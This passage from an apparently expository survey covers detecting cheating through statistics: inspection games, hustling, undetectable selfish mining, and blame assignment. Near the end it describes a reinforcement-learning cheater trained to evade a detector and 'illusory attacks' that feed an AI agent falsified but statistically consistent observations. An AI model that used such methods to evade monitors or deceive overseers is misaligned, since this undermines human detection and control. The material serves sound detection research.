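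Against this plan, the weights mᵢ/σᵢ² are all equal, so the inspector's best test uses the sum x₁ + … + xₙ. If the inspector uses the sum, the operator gains nothing by dividing the diversion differently, because the sum's average rises by M however it is divided. The two strategies therefore form an equilibrium. Avenhaus and Zamir credit the solution to a 1986 book by Avenhaus.

An example with four periods shows what the sum protects against. Each period's error has a standard deviation of 1, the operator diverts a total of 4, and the inspector allows 5% false alarms overall:

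| Inspector's test | Detection if the operator takes 1 in each period | Detection if the operator takes 4 at once |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all four differences | 64% | 64% |
| Each difference on its own | 37% | 96% |

Testing each period separately works very well against a crude thief, but an operator who knows about the test will spread the diversion over many periods. An inspector who tests the sum instead gives up a 96% chance of catching the crude thief to avoid having only a 37% chance of catching the operator who spreads the diversion.

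Real differences are correlated, because the closing inventory of one period is the opening inventory of the next. If the inspector overestimates that inventory, one period seems to have gained material and the next to have lost it, and the two errors cancel in the sum. The same proof works with these correlations, and Avenhaus and Zamir point out that the inspector's best test then does not use any inventory taken between the beginning and the end.

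### What the solution implies for unequal stakes

The accounting game also shows how the opponent in the stakes example should have cheated to avoid detection. The standard deviation of a round's result equals its stake. The opponent is hardest to detect when the average amount it takes from a round is proportional to the square of the stake, so the share of rounds it forces is proportional to the stake. To win 0.45 per round, it forces 8.9% of the large rounds and 0.9% of the small ones, all against the learner. No test can then do better than net winnings, which still need about 2,700 rounds to reveal the cheating.

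Returning the small wins made the opponent undetectable to a learner who counted only wins, but it cut the number of rounds the best test needs from 2,700 to 1,080. The plan that is hardest for the best test to detect lowers the learner's win rate to about 47.5%, so a learner who counts only wins would catch it after about 4,500 rounds. To choose between these plans, the opponent has to guess how the learner keeps records.

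### Whether to cheat at all

So far the operator has already decided to divert. Avenhaus and Zamir add that decision by giving the outcomes values. For the operator, an undetected diversion is worth 1, a detected one costs b, and a false alarm costs h. With miss probability β and false-alarm probability α, diverting is worth (1 + b)β − b on average, and honesty is worth −hα. In equilibrium the inspector sets the alarm threshold so that the two are equal:

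β = (b − hα)/(1 + b).

In the four-period example, with b = 2 and h = 0.5, this gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% and a detection probability of only about a third. The inspector can be lenient because the penalty for detection is twice the gain from success.

The operator still diverts with some probability between 0 and 1. If the operator were certain to be honest, the inspector would never raise an alarm, so diversion would be safe. Avenhaus, Zamir and Akira Okada showed that if the inspector instead announces a test in advance and is bound by it, the operator behaves legally in the only equilibrium, although diversion would have the same payoff. A threshold slightly stricter than the equilibrium one gives honesty the higher payoff.

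### What the cumulative test costs in time

An inspector who waits for the final sum may discover a theft long after it began. Avenhaus and Zamir study this delay by solving a two-period game in which the inspector may raise an alarm after either period. If early detection has no extra value, the inspector ignores the first difference and tests only the sum at the end. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, give the intuition that a later decision uses more information and has no disadvantage.

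Avenhaus and Zamir then add a penalty for the inspector, equal to a constant d times the amount diverted in the first period. They also let the operator abandon a diversion halfway. The resulting equations are too complex to solve by hand, so they compute equilibria in which the operator either stays honest or follows a single plan. They conjecture that every equilibrium has this form but don't prove it. For one set of payoffs, in which detection costs the operator twice the value of a successful diversion, the results are:

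| Penalty d | Share taken in the first period | False alarms | Diversions detected in either period | Diversions detected in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 8.0% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 8.5% | 39% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 10.6% | 40% | 8% |

The last column follows from their alarm thresholds. As the penalty for delay rises, the inspector lowers the first threshold and the operator responds by taking less in the first period, but the overall detection rate barely changes. Even with the highest penalty, the inspector catches only about one diverter in twelve in the first period. The operator never uses the option to retreat in these equilibria.

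Avenhaus and Okada show that when the game has no fixed end and both sides care about time, the two error probabilities can be replaced, to a first approximation, by the average times to an alarm under legal and illegal behaviour. The CUSUM test trades off these same two quantities, so the result gives a strategic reason for a criterion that statisticians had already adopted for practical work.

### Losing on purpose to raise the stakes

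Giving back a win can also influence what the learner does next. Pool hustlers lose early games on purpose to get the other player to agree to a larger bet. Suppose a hustler who could win 60% of games wins only 40% of the first 20, at a stake of 1, and then plays the next 20 at full strength at a stake of 10. On average, the hustler loses 4 units in the early games and gains 40 in the later ones.

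On average the learner wins 12 of the first 20 games and 8 of the next 20, which is half of the 40. The fall from 12 to 8 is weak evidence of cheating, because a learner playing an honest opponent of equal strength would do at least that much better in the first 20 games than in the next 20 about 13% of the time. Even a learner who knew the pattern in advance would need about 270 games to hold both error rates to 5%, which is longer than most hustlers stay.

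But a learner may not need to detect the hustle. In *Hustling in Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Execution*, Archibald and Shoham study games in which players can't always carry out the shot they intend, and one player's true skill is not common knowledge. They give a *hustle-proof* strategy for zero-sum games. According to Archibald's *Skill and billiards* (2011), this strategy guarantees a player who doesn't know the opponent's skill the same payoff as one who does. The private coin gives the learner a similar guarantee in matching pennies. A learner with a hustle-proof strategy can still lose money by accepting a bet against a better player.

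### Opponents who exploit a learner's counts

Some learners choose their moves by assuming that the opponent's future play will resemble the past. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, study how much an opponent can gain from that assumption. Their learner is *count-based*, meaning that each move depends only on how often the opponent has played each action, not on the order. The main example is a learner who always picks the action that would have earned the most against the opponent's past moves.

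They treat an opponent as honest if that opponent announces fixed probabilities for each move and sticks to them, so bluffing at random doesn't count as deception. The *deception bonus* is how much more payoff the opponent can get over the whole game from the best possible sequence of moves than from the best announced probabilities.

One of their games is matching pennies with a third option for the learner, which is to sit out the round for a tiny payment. An opponent who announces a fair coin earns nothing on average, and no other announcement does better. But if the opponent alternates between tails and heads, starting with tails, the learner sits out whenever the two counts are equal, except in the first round. Whenever tails is one ahead, the learner plays tails and the opponent shows heads. The learner never wins a round, and over 1,000 rounds the opponent gains 501 pennies.

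The opponent doesn't cheat here, because nobody peeks or alters a result. The opponent's heads and tails are equally frequent, so a frequency test doesn't detect the pattern, but it is obvious from their order. Choosing moves by private coin flips removes the opponent's advantage completely.

The bonus in this example grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In other games it is zero, for instance when one action is best for the learner whatever the opponent does. In another example, the opponent, like a hustler, has to accept a poor result in every other round to set up a large gain in the next. An opponent who always takes the best immediate result earns far less.

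Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best deceptive sequence against this learner is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for all games unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The learner can't rely on this for protection, because the same paper gives exact methods for cases where the game or the learner's memory is small, and alternating two moves takes no calculation. Changing the learning rule is a better protection, since earlier work cited in the paper identifies rules that leave no deception bonus.

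### Simulated cheaters trained against a detector

In these models the opponent calculates the best plan. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for ESP Cheater Simulation* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead lets a simulated cheater learn by trial and error while a detector learns to catch it. The cheats it studies reveal hidden information in video games, such as enemies behind a wall. They leave the game's files unchanged, and players rarely admit to using them, so developers have few reliable examples for building a detector, whereas in a simulation the researchers know who cheated.

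The experiments used two simple games. In one, a player collects five items on an 11-by-11 grid, with walls and lava in the way. The honest player sees only a 3-by-3 area ahead, and the cheater sees the whole grid. The other is blackjack, where the cheater can see the dealer's hidden card and the order of the deck. Before any attempt to hide the cheating, the blackjack cheater earned an average of 0.70 per hand, compared with −0.03 for the honest player. On the grid, the cheater finished in about 46 steps instead of the honest player's 62.

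The adaptive cheater mixed honest and fully dishonest play and learned when to use each. A single setting controlled how heavily avoiding detection was weighted against earning rewards. The detector was a neural network that examined one complete game at a time. Park and colleagues evaluated the detector mainly by the probability that it gave a randomly chosen cheater's game a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest game. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

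When the cheater put little weight on concealment, training against it improved the detector because it exposed the detector to a wider variety of cheating. When the cheater put a high weight on concealment, it took less direct routes on the grid and bet less aggressively at blackjack, and the detector's score fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. At a detector score of 0.6, the cheater kept about 30–40% of the advantage it had gained from unrestrained cheating.

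When Park and colleagues froze the detector and let only the cheater learn, the cheater earned more at the same level of detection. Among detectors that were kept updated, one that examined the whole course of play did better than those that used only the length of the game or only the reward. All three designs performed almost equally badly when frozen.

The cheater had an unrealistic advantage, since it received the detector's exact suspicion score after each game. A real cheater usually learns only whether they have been banned. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that real games involve many players who are far from optimal.

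The detector was also limited because it judged each game on its own. If the suspicion scores are roughly normally distributed, a score of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between honest and dishonest games. A learner who added up the scores of independent games by the same player would need (3.29/0.36)², or about 85 games, to hold both error rates to 5%. At a score of 0.55, it would need about 340. Park and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across several games. A cheater facing a detector that combined games would have to cheat less and less often as the record grew, or lower the detector's score to 0.5.

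## When no amount of data reveals the cheating

A longer record eventually exposes an opponent who cheats at a fixed rate, but only if the cheating changes the distribution of the record, and some cheating doesn't. For example, a learner who wrote down only wins and losses could never detect the opponent who returned small wins and took large ones.

Call any full account of how an honest game could run, including the opponent's skill, an *honest world*. Suppose cheating gives the whole record a distribution Q, and the learner can't rule out an honest world that also gives it Q. Every test accuses on some list A of possible records. The chance of catching the cheater is Q(A), and so is the chance of accusing the honest opponent in that world. A learner who limits false alarms to 5% therefore catches the cheater at most 5% of the time. The argument holds for any number of rounds. Cheating is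 *identifiable* only if it gives the record a distribution that no honest world could produce. (An opponent who also reports the results can choose Q freely, which makes that case harder.)

More rounds can also be useless when the match is not exact. Suppose the opponent forces a loss in the first round of matching pennies and plays honestly from then on. The first loss is twice as likely under cheating as under honest play, and the later rounds provide no evidence. With 5% false alarms, the best test catches this opponent 10% of the time, however many rounds are played. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example, in which only the first coin of a series has a different bias.

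### More than one honest world

The learner usually has to allow for several honest worlds. Because it doesn't know which one is real, the false-alarm rate means the highest rate in any of them. Cheating is undetectable if it matches any one of these worlds or a *mixture* of them, meaning a world picked at random before the game.

For example, suppose an honest opponent is either a novice who wins 30% of rounds or an expert who wins 70%. A dishonest novice tosses a coin before the game. On heads the novice plays honestly, and on tails the novice forces 57% of the rounds, which raises the win rate to 70%. The record looks exactly like an honest novice's after heads and an honest expert's after tails. A test flags this cheater with a probability equal to the average of its false-alarm rates for honest novices and honest experts, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

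If the novice instead mixes within the game, always forcing 29% of the rounds, the win rate is 50%, halfway between the two honest rates. A single round then has the same distribution as one round from the mixture, but a long record will contain about 50% wins, which neither honest opponent would produce. Ramdas and colleagues use coins with these two biases to warn against confusing the two kinds of mixing.

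A theorem that Kraft published in 1955, and credited to Lucien Le Cam, covers the general case. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, restate it. In the terms used here, a test can catch every kind of cheating under consideration with a probability at least δ above its false-alarm rate if and only if

TV(any mixture of honest worlds, any mixture of cheating worlds) ≥ δ.

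The largest possible gap equals the smallest such distance, as *Power Bounds and Efficiency Loss for Asymptotically Optimal Tests in IV Regression* (2026) notes.

Bertanha and Moreira also show that if mixtures of honest worlds come arbitrarily close to every cheating world, no test catches any cheater at a rate above its false-alarm rate. They trace results of this kind to Bahadur and Savage, who showed in 1956 that no useful test can tell whether an average is zero without some restriction on the possible distributions.

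If prizes are unlimited, an opponent can explain the learner's losses by claiming that the game has a large prize too rare to have appeared yet. Suppose the learner wins 47.5% of rounds at a stake of 1, losing 0.05 per round on average. The opponent says the game is fair because one round in a million pays a prize of 50,000. Over 1,000 rounds, the claimed game and the same game without the prize differ by a total variation distance of at most 0.001. The learner could test this claim with a longer record, but the opponent could then claim a larger and rarer prize. If the rules cap the prizes, this excuse fails once the record is long enough.

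Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, consider a finite list of honest distributions and all their mixtures. They prove that if the cheating distribution lies outside this set, some bet makes no profit on average under any honest distribution but increases the logarithm of the bettor's wealth on average under cheating.

### An opponent of unknown skill

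In a game of skill, the learner may not know how often an honest opponent would win. Suppose honest opponents could win up to 55% of the rounds. This one would win 50% by honest play, but forces 10% of the rounds, chosen at random and always against the learner. The opponent's win rate is then

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55.

An honest player who wins 55% of rounds, each independent of the others, would produce the same distribution of wins and losses as the cheater, including their order, so looking for streaks and bursts doesn't help. To limit false alarms to 5% over 10,000 rounds, the learner can accuse only if the opponent wins at least about 5,582. The cheater also reaches that cutoff 5% of the time. Over a million rounds, the cutoff rises to about 550,800 wins, and the cheater's chance of reaching it is still 5%.

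If the opponent forces 12% of the rounds, the win rate rises to 56%, one percentage point above the honest maximum of 55%. The learner can now detect the cheating, but only from that one-point difference, so holding both error rates to 5% takes about 26,700 rounds. It would take about 750 if the learner knew the opponent's skill.

The learner can also bet during the game. The score starts at 1, and the learner multiplies it by 56/55 after each opponent win and by 44/45 after each opponent loss. The score's expected value stays constant against a 55% player and falls against a weaker one, so the score is an e-process for the whole honest range. It reaches 20 after about 14,800 rounds on average against the 12% cheater.

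The range of honest skill translates directly into a range for the cheating rate. If the opponent's long-run win rate is r, honest skill is s, and every forced round goes against the learner, then

ε = (r − s)/(1 − s).

| Opponent's long-run win rate | Cheating rate if honest skill is 45–55% | Cheating rate if honest skill is 49–51% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0–9% | 0–2% |
| 55% | 0–18% | 8–12% |
| 60% | 11–27% | 18–22% |

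These ranges remain even after infinitely many rounds. A short record adds sampling error to them.

The upper ends of the ranges also depend on the assumption that the opponent never forces a round in the learner's favour. Without it, there is no upper limit on the cheating rate, even in matching pennies, where the learner knows the honest law. If the learner wins 45% of rounds, the opponent may have forced 10% of rounds and made the learner lose all of them, forced 20% and made the learner lose three-quarters of them, or forced every round and made the learner lose 55%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains that, in general, when one part of a mixture is unknown, some of the known part can always be counted as belonging to the unknown part.

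The learner can still work out the minimum share of rounds that were forced. Let F be the distribution of a recorded round and H the honest law. As *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) explains, the largest share of H that F could contain is the smallest value of F(x)/H(x) over all outcomes x. Here the ratios are 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 and 0.55/0.50 = 1.10, so at most 90% of the rounds were honest. At least 10% were therefore forced, and possibly all of them.

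The result also changes if honest skill can vary. If skill is unknown but constant, the mixtures of honest worlds are the *exchangeable* sequences, in which every ordering of the same wins and losses is equally likely. Ramdas and colleagues build an e-process for this case that compares the best-fitting constant win rate with models in which each outcome depends on the one before. An opponent who cheats in bursts may therefore be detectable even if their skill is unknown. But if honest skill could change arbitrarily between rounds, an honest world could produce any record, and no test would work.

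### What else to record

Recording more about each round can make the cheating identifiable, because it then stays hidden only if everything the learner records could also have come from an honest opponent. The most direct way to narrow the range is to measure the opponent's skill separately, for example in supervised games. The second column of ranges in the table shows how much this can help.

*Move quality* links skill to results. Suppose honest players who win 55% of rounds make a serious mistake in 10% of them, and those who win 50% do so in 15%. A 50% player who forces a win in 10% of rounds may win as often as the stronger player but make mistakes in 15% of rounds. The learner needs about 470 rounds to tell these two mistake rates apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error. This test works if the cheating changes the result but not the moves. An opponent who receives better moves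 from a helper can imitate a stronger player in both results and moves.

*Timing* can reveal an opponent who needs a moment to peek. Suppose honest players of every skill take more than ten seconds in 5% of rounds, and the cheater takes that long in half of the forced rounds. If 10% of rounds are forced, the share of slow rounds rises to 9.5%, which the learner can detect in about 350 rounds. But the opponent can avoid detection by peeking more quickly, or by waiting before every move if honest players might do the same.

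The learner can also compare rounds in which the opponent can and can't cheat, which cancels out the opponent's unknown skill. If an opponent who honestly wins 50% of rounds can cheat only when dealing, deals half the rounds and forces a win in 20% of those, they win 60% of their own deals and 50% of the learner's. Detecting this difference takes about 1,070 rounds if dealing gives no honest advantage. The learner can compare high-stakes and low-stakes rounds in the same way if the cheater forces wins mainly when the stakes are high. But an honest player may also concentrate harder when more money is at stake, so the learner has to allow for some difference even without cheating.

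### Selfish mining in Bitcoin

Cheating in Bitcoin can be undetectable for a similar reason, except that the unknown is network delay rather than skill. Bitcoin stores payments in a chain of blocks. Computers called *miners* compete to add the next block by repeating a calculation until one of them succeeds by luck. A miner with a share m of the total computing power finds the next block with probability m. Miners are supposed to extend the longest chain they know of and publish each new block immediately. They earn a reward for each of their blocks in the final longest chain, but nothing for a block left outside it, called an *orphan*.

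Honest miners sometimes produce orphans too. If two miners find blocks at nearly the same time, before either has heard of the other's block, the chain forks. Longer network delays cause more forks.

Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed that a miner can profit by deliberately creating forks, a strategy called *selfish mining*. The selfish miner keeps new blocks secret and builds on them. When the others publish a block at the same height, the selfish miner publishes a competing one. If the secret chain is longer, the selfish miner can orphan the honest miners' blocks. The selfish miner also loses some blocks, but can still end up with a larger share of the blocks that earn rewards. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (Bahrani and Weinberg, 2023) explains that the strategy is profitable for any miner with more than a third of the computing power, even if everyone else sides against that miner in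 every tie.

Ordinary selfish mining leaves a trace in the order of the forks. Take a selfish miner with 40% of the computing power on a network where forks never occur naturally:

- After a height without a fork, the next height has a fork if the selfish miner finds the next block, which has probability 40%.
- After one fork, the next height has a fork only if the selfish miner finds both of the next two blocks, which has probability 16%.
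- After two forks in a row, the selfish miner has a large enough lead that the next height has a fork unless the others find the next two blocks. The probability is 64%.

In Bahrani and Weinberg's model of an honest network, forks occur independently at each height with a fixed probability. They prove that no network delay can explain the dependence that selfish mining creates. An observer can test for this dependence from the shape of the chain, including the orphans, without knowing who made each block or when.

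### How a selfish miner can imitate a slower network

Bahrani and Weinberg's variant removes this dependence. The miner picks a target fork rate f and gives up some opportunities to create a fork. Let P be the probability, given the game so far, that the miner will find a block at the next height that it can safely keep secret. A block is safe if the miner doesn't need to publish it immediately to win an earlier fork. When the miner finds such a block, it uses the block for a fork with probability f/P and otherwise publishes it early. The probability of a fork is then P × f/P = f, whatever happened before.

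For a miner with 40% of the computing power and a target of 5%, the numbers are:

| Forks just before this height | Chance of a safe block (P) | Chance of using it for a fork (f/P) | Resulting fork rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 12.5% | 5% |
| One | 16% | 31% | 5% |
| Two in a row | 64% | 8% | 5% |

The observer sees exactly the pattern of an honest network with a longer delay. P is never below m², so the method works for any target up to m².

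To see when this pays, let w be the share of forks that the miner wins. For each height of the chain, all miners together produce 1 + f blocks on average. The selfish miner produces m(1 + f) of these and loses (1 − w)f as orphans, so the miner's share of the rewards is

m(1 + f) − (1 − w)f = m + (w − (1 − m))f.

This is more than the honest share m only if w exceeds 1 − m. When forks are rare, the miner loses a fork only if the others find both of the next two blocks, so w is about 1 − (1 − m)². The miner therefore makes a profit if (1 − m)² is less than m, which means

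m > (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 38.2%.

Bahrani and Weinberg extend the result to networks with natural forks, where a share of 38.2% is again enough. They also show that a miner who starts from a network without forks needs only about 35.9% if the observer accepts a fork rate as high as m². These shares are enough for a profit, but smaller ones may be too.

A miner who avoids detection gives up most of the extra profit from cheating. By their formulas, a miner with 40% of the computing power earns at least 40.3% of the rewards when the fork rate is 5%, and at least 41.6% at the highest rate allowed, 16%. Ordinary selfish mining would earn about 48%.

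### What a measurement of network delay would change

The imitation relies on the observer not knowing the true network delay. If an independent measurement showed that honest miners on this network should produce forks at 1% of heights, a rate of 1.5% would be suspicious. Telling the two rates apart with 5% false positive and false negative rates takes about 5,300 blocks, or about 37 days at one block every ten minutes. But the miner can still stay within the measurement's margin of error by adding fewer forks, for a smaller profit.

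The proof also assumes that natural forks occur independently at each height and that the observer ignores timing. A selfish miner creates blocks before the competing honest ones, so message times and timestamps might reveal the strategy. Bahrani and Weinberg think it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a profitable strategy to imitate the timing of a slow network. However, miners can easily falsify timestamps.

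A poor choice of honest world can make innocent behaviour look suspicious. Bahrani and Weinberg discuss an earlier study that looked for miners who found consecutive blocks too often. It found irregular patterns in five cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin. But miners who favour their own blocks in natural ties would also produce such runs, and the study acknowledged that selfish mining was not the only explanation.

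Uncertainty about what would happen if everyone were honest doesn't always help a cheater. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a lottery that the cryptocurrency Algorand proposed to choose who adds each block. Every coin whose owner is online receives a random number, and the smallest number wins. The winning number also determines the next draw. A participant with several accounts can withhold the smallest number if another of their accounts would then win and give them a better chance in the next round.

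An observer who doesn't know how many coins are online has to compare the winning numbers with honest play at every possible coin count. Withholding makes the winning number larger in one round and tends to make it smaller in the next. Cai and colleagues prove that if a participant has less than about 38% of the coins, no profitable strategy produces winning numbers that match honest play at any coin count. If the number of coins online varies by up to a fraction δ around an unknown level, undetectable cheating can win at most an extra 2δ of the rounds, or 2% when the variation is 1%.

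### Undetectable deviations in repeated games

Game theorists also study which departures from an agreement the other players can never notice in repeated games where players don't see one another's moves directly. Ehud Lehrer examined this in a series of papers around 1990. In his two-player games, a deviation is undetectable only if it gives the other player the same signals as the agreed move and leaves the deviator with at least as much information as that move would have.

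The second condition matters because the cheater has to keep up the pretence later. A guard who must read a dial and report the number an hour later can skip the reading unnoticed, but then has to guess the number. A card player who peeks at a hidden card and then makes the agreed move meets both conditions. The peeking becomes detectable only if the player uses the information in a way that changes what the other player sees.

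If the game goes on indefinitely and only long-run payoffs matter, the players can deter a detectable deviation by punishing it later. An agreement is then stable, roughly, if no undetectable deviation is profitable.

In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin gave conditions for games with public outcomes. Each action a player could take has a row of numbers, which are the probabilities of the public outcomes when everyone else follows the agreement. *Individual identifiability*, called individual full rank in the paper, requires that no row be a weighted sum of the others. Any change in how often the player uses each action then changes the distribution of outcomes.

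In matching pennies, the rows for the learner's chances of winning and losing are (½, ½) for honest play, (0, 1) for a forced loss and (1, 0) for a forced win. The condition fails because the honest row is the average of the other two. An opponent who forces wins and losses equally often therefore gives the learner the same overall chances as honest play.

Rock-paper-scissors has a third outcome, the draw. If the learner picks moves at random and the opponent plays honestly, a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely. An opponent who forces a win in 5% of rounds and a loss in another 5% lowers the share of draws from 33.3% to 30%, which takes about 2,100 rounds to detect. The opponent can avoid detection by forcing draws as well. This gives four rows of only three numbers each, so the condition must fail again. This balanced cheating earns the opponent nothing, so it would not destabilise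 an agreement in Lehrer's sense.

*Pairwise identifiability* concerns whether one player's deviations can be told apart from another's by their outcomes. Suppose Alice and Bob work on a series of projects. Each project succeeds with probability 80% if both work, and 50% if either shirks. A long series of failures shows that somebody is shirking, but the pattern is the same whether it is Alice or Bob.

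The formal condition uses the *rank* of a table, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. When the two players' tables are stacked, the combined rank must equal the sum of their separate ranks minus 1, because both tables contain the row for following the agreement. Alice's and Bob's tables each have rank 2, so the combined rank would have to be 3, but a table with two outcomes can't have a rank above 2. Counting late and faulty projects separately could solve this. If Alice's shirking raises only the share of late projects, from 10% to 40%, and Bob's raises only the share of faulty ones, also from 10% to 40%, the combined rank is 3.

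Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used conditions of this kind to show when sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation despite noisy outcomes. With pairwise identifiability, the players can respond to evidence against one of them by shifting rewards from that player to the other, instead of punishing both.

### Detecting a deviation and blaming the right player

Detecting cheating doesn't always identify the cheater. Bitcoin miners use pseudonyms, for example, so an observer can prove that somebody is mining selfishly without knowing who it is. This problem doesn't arise in Alon and colleagues' random-walk example, because the referee sees Alice's and Bob's reported coin tosses separately.

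Their bound on wrongly blaming an innocent player, 2√((k − 1)η), depends on η, an upper limit on the chance that k honest players miss the target. The proof for two players starts with a referee who knows how each of them would deviate. For each record z that misses the target, let Λ_A(z) and Λ_B(z) be the likelihood ratios for a deviation by Alice and by Bob. The referee blames the player with the larger ratio. Suppose Alice deviates, and let E be the set of records for which the referee wrongly blames Bob. If P is the honest distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

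(Σ Λ_A(z)P(z))² ≤ (Σ Λ_A(z)²P(z)) · (Σ P(z)),

where every sum runs over E. The left side is the square of the probability of blaming Bob by mistake. On E, Λ_A is at most Λ_B, so the first sum on the right is at most Σ Λ_AΛ_B P. That is the probability of E if both players deviated, so it can't exceed 1. The last sum is at most η. The probability of a mistake is therefore at most √η.

A real referee doesn't know the deviations in advance. Alon and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the referee and an adversary who picks the deviator and the strategy. The minimax theorem then gives a single randomised rule that works against every deviation. Making this rule deterministic at most doubles the error, which accounts for the factor of 2.

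No rule can do much better in general. In one of the paper's examples, each of two players should pick 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and they miss the target only if both pick 1. Two honest players miss 1% of the time. If one player always picks 1, they miss 10% of the time, and the record of a miss is the same whichever player deviated. The referee must blame one of them, so if the other is the deviator, the referee blames an innocent player 10% of the time, which is half of what the general bound allows.

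The general bound also applies to games of fixed length, but it may require a very long record. For a marker that starts ten steps from the origin, it gives approximately:

| Tosses | Chance that two honest players never reach the origin | Limit on wrongly blaming the honest player |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | none (the bound exceeds 100%) |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 18% |
| 100 million | 0.08% | 6% |

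Alon and colleagues prove that a suitable rule exists, but they have no efficient general method for finding it. A linear program can find one for a game of fixed length, but the program's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds. Their explicit rule for the random walk has a much weaker error guarantee than the general bound.

The theorem also assumes that only one player deviates. In another of the paper's examples, Alice should choose between two actions at random, Bob should always choose the first, and the target requires only that Bob do so. If both deviate, the referee can identify Bob immediately but cannot detect Alice's deviation.

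## When the opponent also reports the results

If the opponent also records who won each round, it can force as many rounds as it likes and report different results. All the learner's tests compare the record with the honest law, and the opponent can write a record that matches that law exactly.

### How to invent an honest record

Change matching pennies so that the learner passes its penny to the opponent under a cup. The opponent compares the two pennies out of the learner's sight, then announces its own side and the winner. In each round, the opponent can do the following:

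1. Ignore the real result.
2. Toss a fair coin in private to decide which winner to report.
3. Report whichever side of its own penny fits that result. If the learner's penny shows heads and the coin picks the learner as the winner, the opponent reports heads.

The learner sees the sides it picked at random, a reported winner who is equally likely to be either player, and reported pennies that are always consistent with that winner. An honest opponent who chose its side by tossing a fair coin would produce the same distribution, so the learner cannot detect the cheating, however many rounds it plays.

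The method works in other games too. Before each report, the opponent considers everything the learner knows, which is the learner's own moves and all earlier reports. It then draws the next report with the probabilities that honest play would give. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rounds shows that the whole record has the same distribution as under honest play. The reports don't depend on what the opponent really did, so the record contains no evidence of cheating.

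The opponent has to be able to sample from the distribution of honest results, but it doesn't need a formula for that distribution. It could play honest games against an accomplice and report those results. Inventing results by feel is riskier, because people who do this fall into the kind of patterns that Hagelbarger's machine exploited.

### What an invented record can earn

If the players settle every stake according to the report, an honest-looking record earns the opponent nothing. Such a record gives the learner half the wins on average, so the opponent pays out as much as it takes in.

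When payments follow the reports, lying about the results is no better for the opponent than forcing them. To gain an average of 0.1 stakes per round, the opponent has to report that the learner won only 45% of the rounds. This is the same win rate the learner would have against an opponent who forces the result in 10% of rounds, and the learner can detect it in about 1,080 rounds.

But the payments have to be real. A dishonest fund manager can report plausible returns for years while spending the deposits, because the clients see only a reported balance. The reports start to cost the manager money when clients withdraw.

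### Checking reports against the learner's own moves and money

In the cup game, the opponent could fit each report to the learner's penny because it saw that penny first. If the learner instead keeps its penny covered until the opponent has announced its own side and the winner, an invented winner will be consistent with the two pennies only half the time. A single inconsistency proves that the report is false. If the opponent invents the results of 10% of the rounds, about 5% of all rounds will have an inconsistent report, and the learner has a 95% chance of finding one within 59 rounds.

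The learner can also check the reports against an account balance. Suppose a third party settles the true result of every round in the learner's account. The opponent forces losses in 10% of 1,000 rounds but reports results that look honest. The account falls by 100 stakes on average, while the reported results add up to roughly zero, with a standard deviation of 32. The learner doesn't need a statistical test, because any difference between the two totals proves misreporting. The opponent can avoid a difference only by reporting the true total, which means the record must reflect the losses.

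Neither check helps if the opponent sees the learner's moves before reporting and the learner can't see its own payoffs. The opponent can then profit from how the learner responds to the reports.

### Illusory attacks

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies this case with AI agents. The learner is a trained agent that observes the state of a system, such as the angle of a pole it has to balance, and chooses an action. The opponent can replace the observations but can't change the system directly. The learner gets no separate reward signal while it acts, so it has no payoffs to check.

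Let H be the distribution of everything the learner observes and does in an episode without an attack, and let G be the corresponding distribution under attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues measure detectability by KL(H‖G). An *illusory attack* lowers the learner's reward as far as possible while keeping this divergence below a chosen limit. A *perfect illusory attack* changes some observations but has a divergence of zero, so no test of the observations and actions can do better than guessing.

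The paper's smallest example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The learner sees the state, picks one of two actions and earns an average reward of 1. An unrestricted attack always shows the wrong state, which reduces the average to 0 but also makes the rarer state appear two-thirds of the time. A one-sided Wald test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch this after 15 episodes on average.

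The perfect attack always shows the wrong state when the system is in the rarer state, and half the time when it is in the more common one. The learner then sees the rarer state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as before. Its average reward is 1/6, so the opponent gives up a sixth of the possible damage to stay completely hidden. A learner who could see its rewards would quickly notice the fall from 1 to 1/6.

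### Results in simulated control tasks

In four standard simulated tasks, the perfect attack follows the recipe for an invented record almost exactly. The opponent shows the learner a mirror image of the true starting state, which is just as likely as the original. It then uses the real physics to calculate each later observation from the previous invented one and the learner's latest action. The learner sees a consistent episode, and in the pole-balancing task it balances the invented pole while the real one falls.

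Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks by trial and error, with a penalty for detectability that increased whenever the attack exceeded the limit. The divergence is hard to estimate, so they instead penalised the gap between each shown observation and the one expected from physics, given the previous shown observation.

The learner used an anomaly detector combined with a CUSUM rule, set to raise a false alarm in 3% of honest episodes. The table shows the average reward, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets. The earlier attack was trained to lower the reward without regard to detection.

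| Task | No attack | Earlier attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
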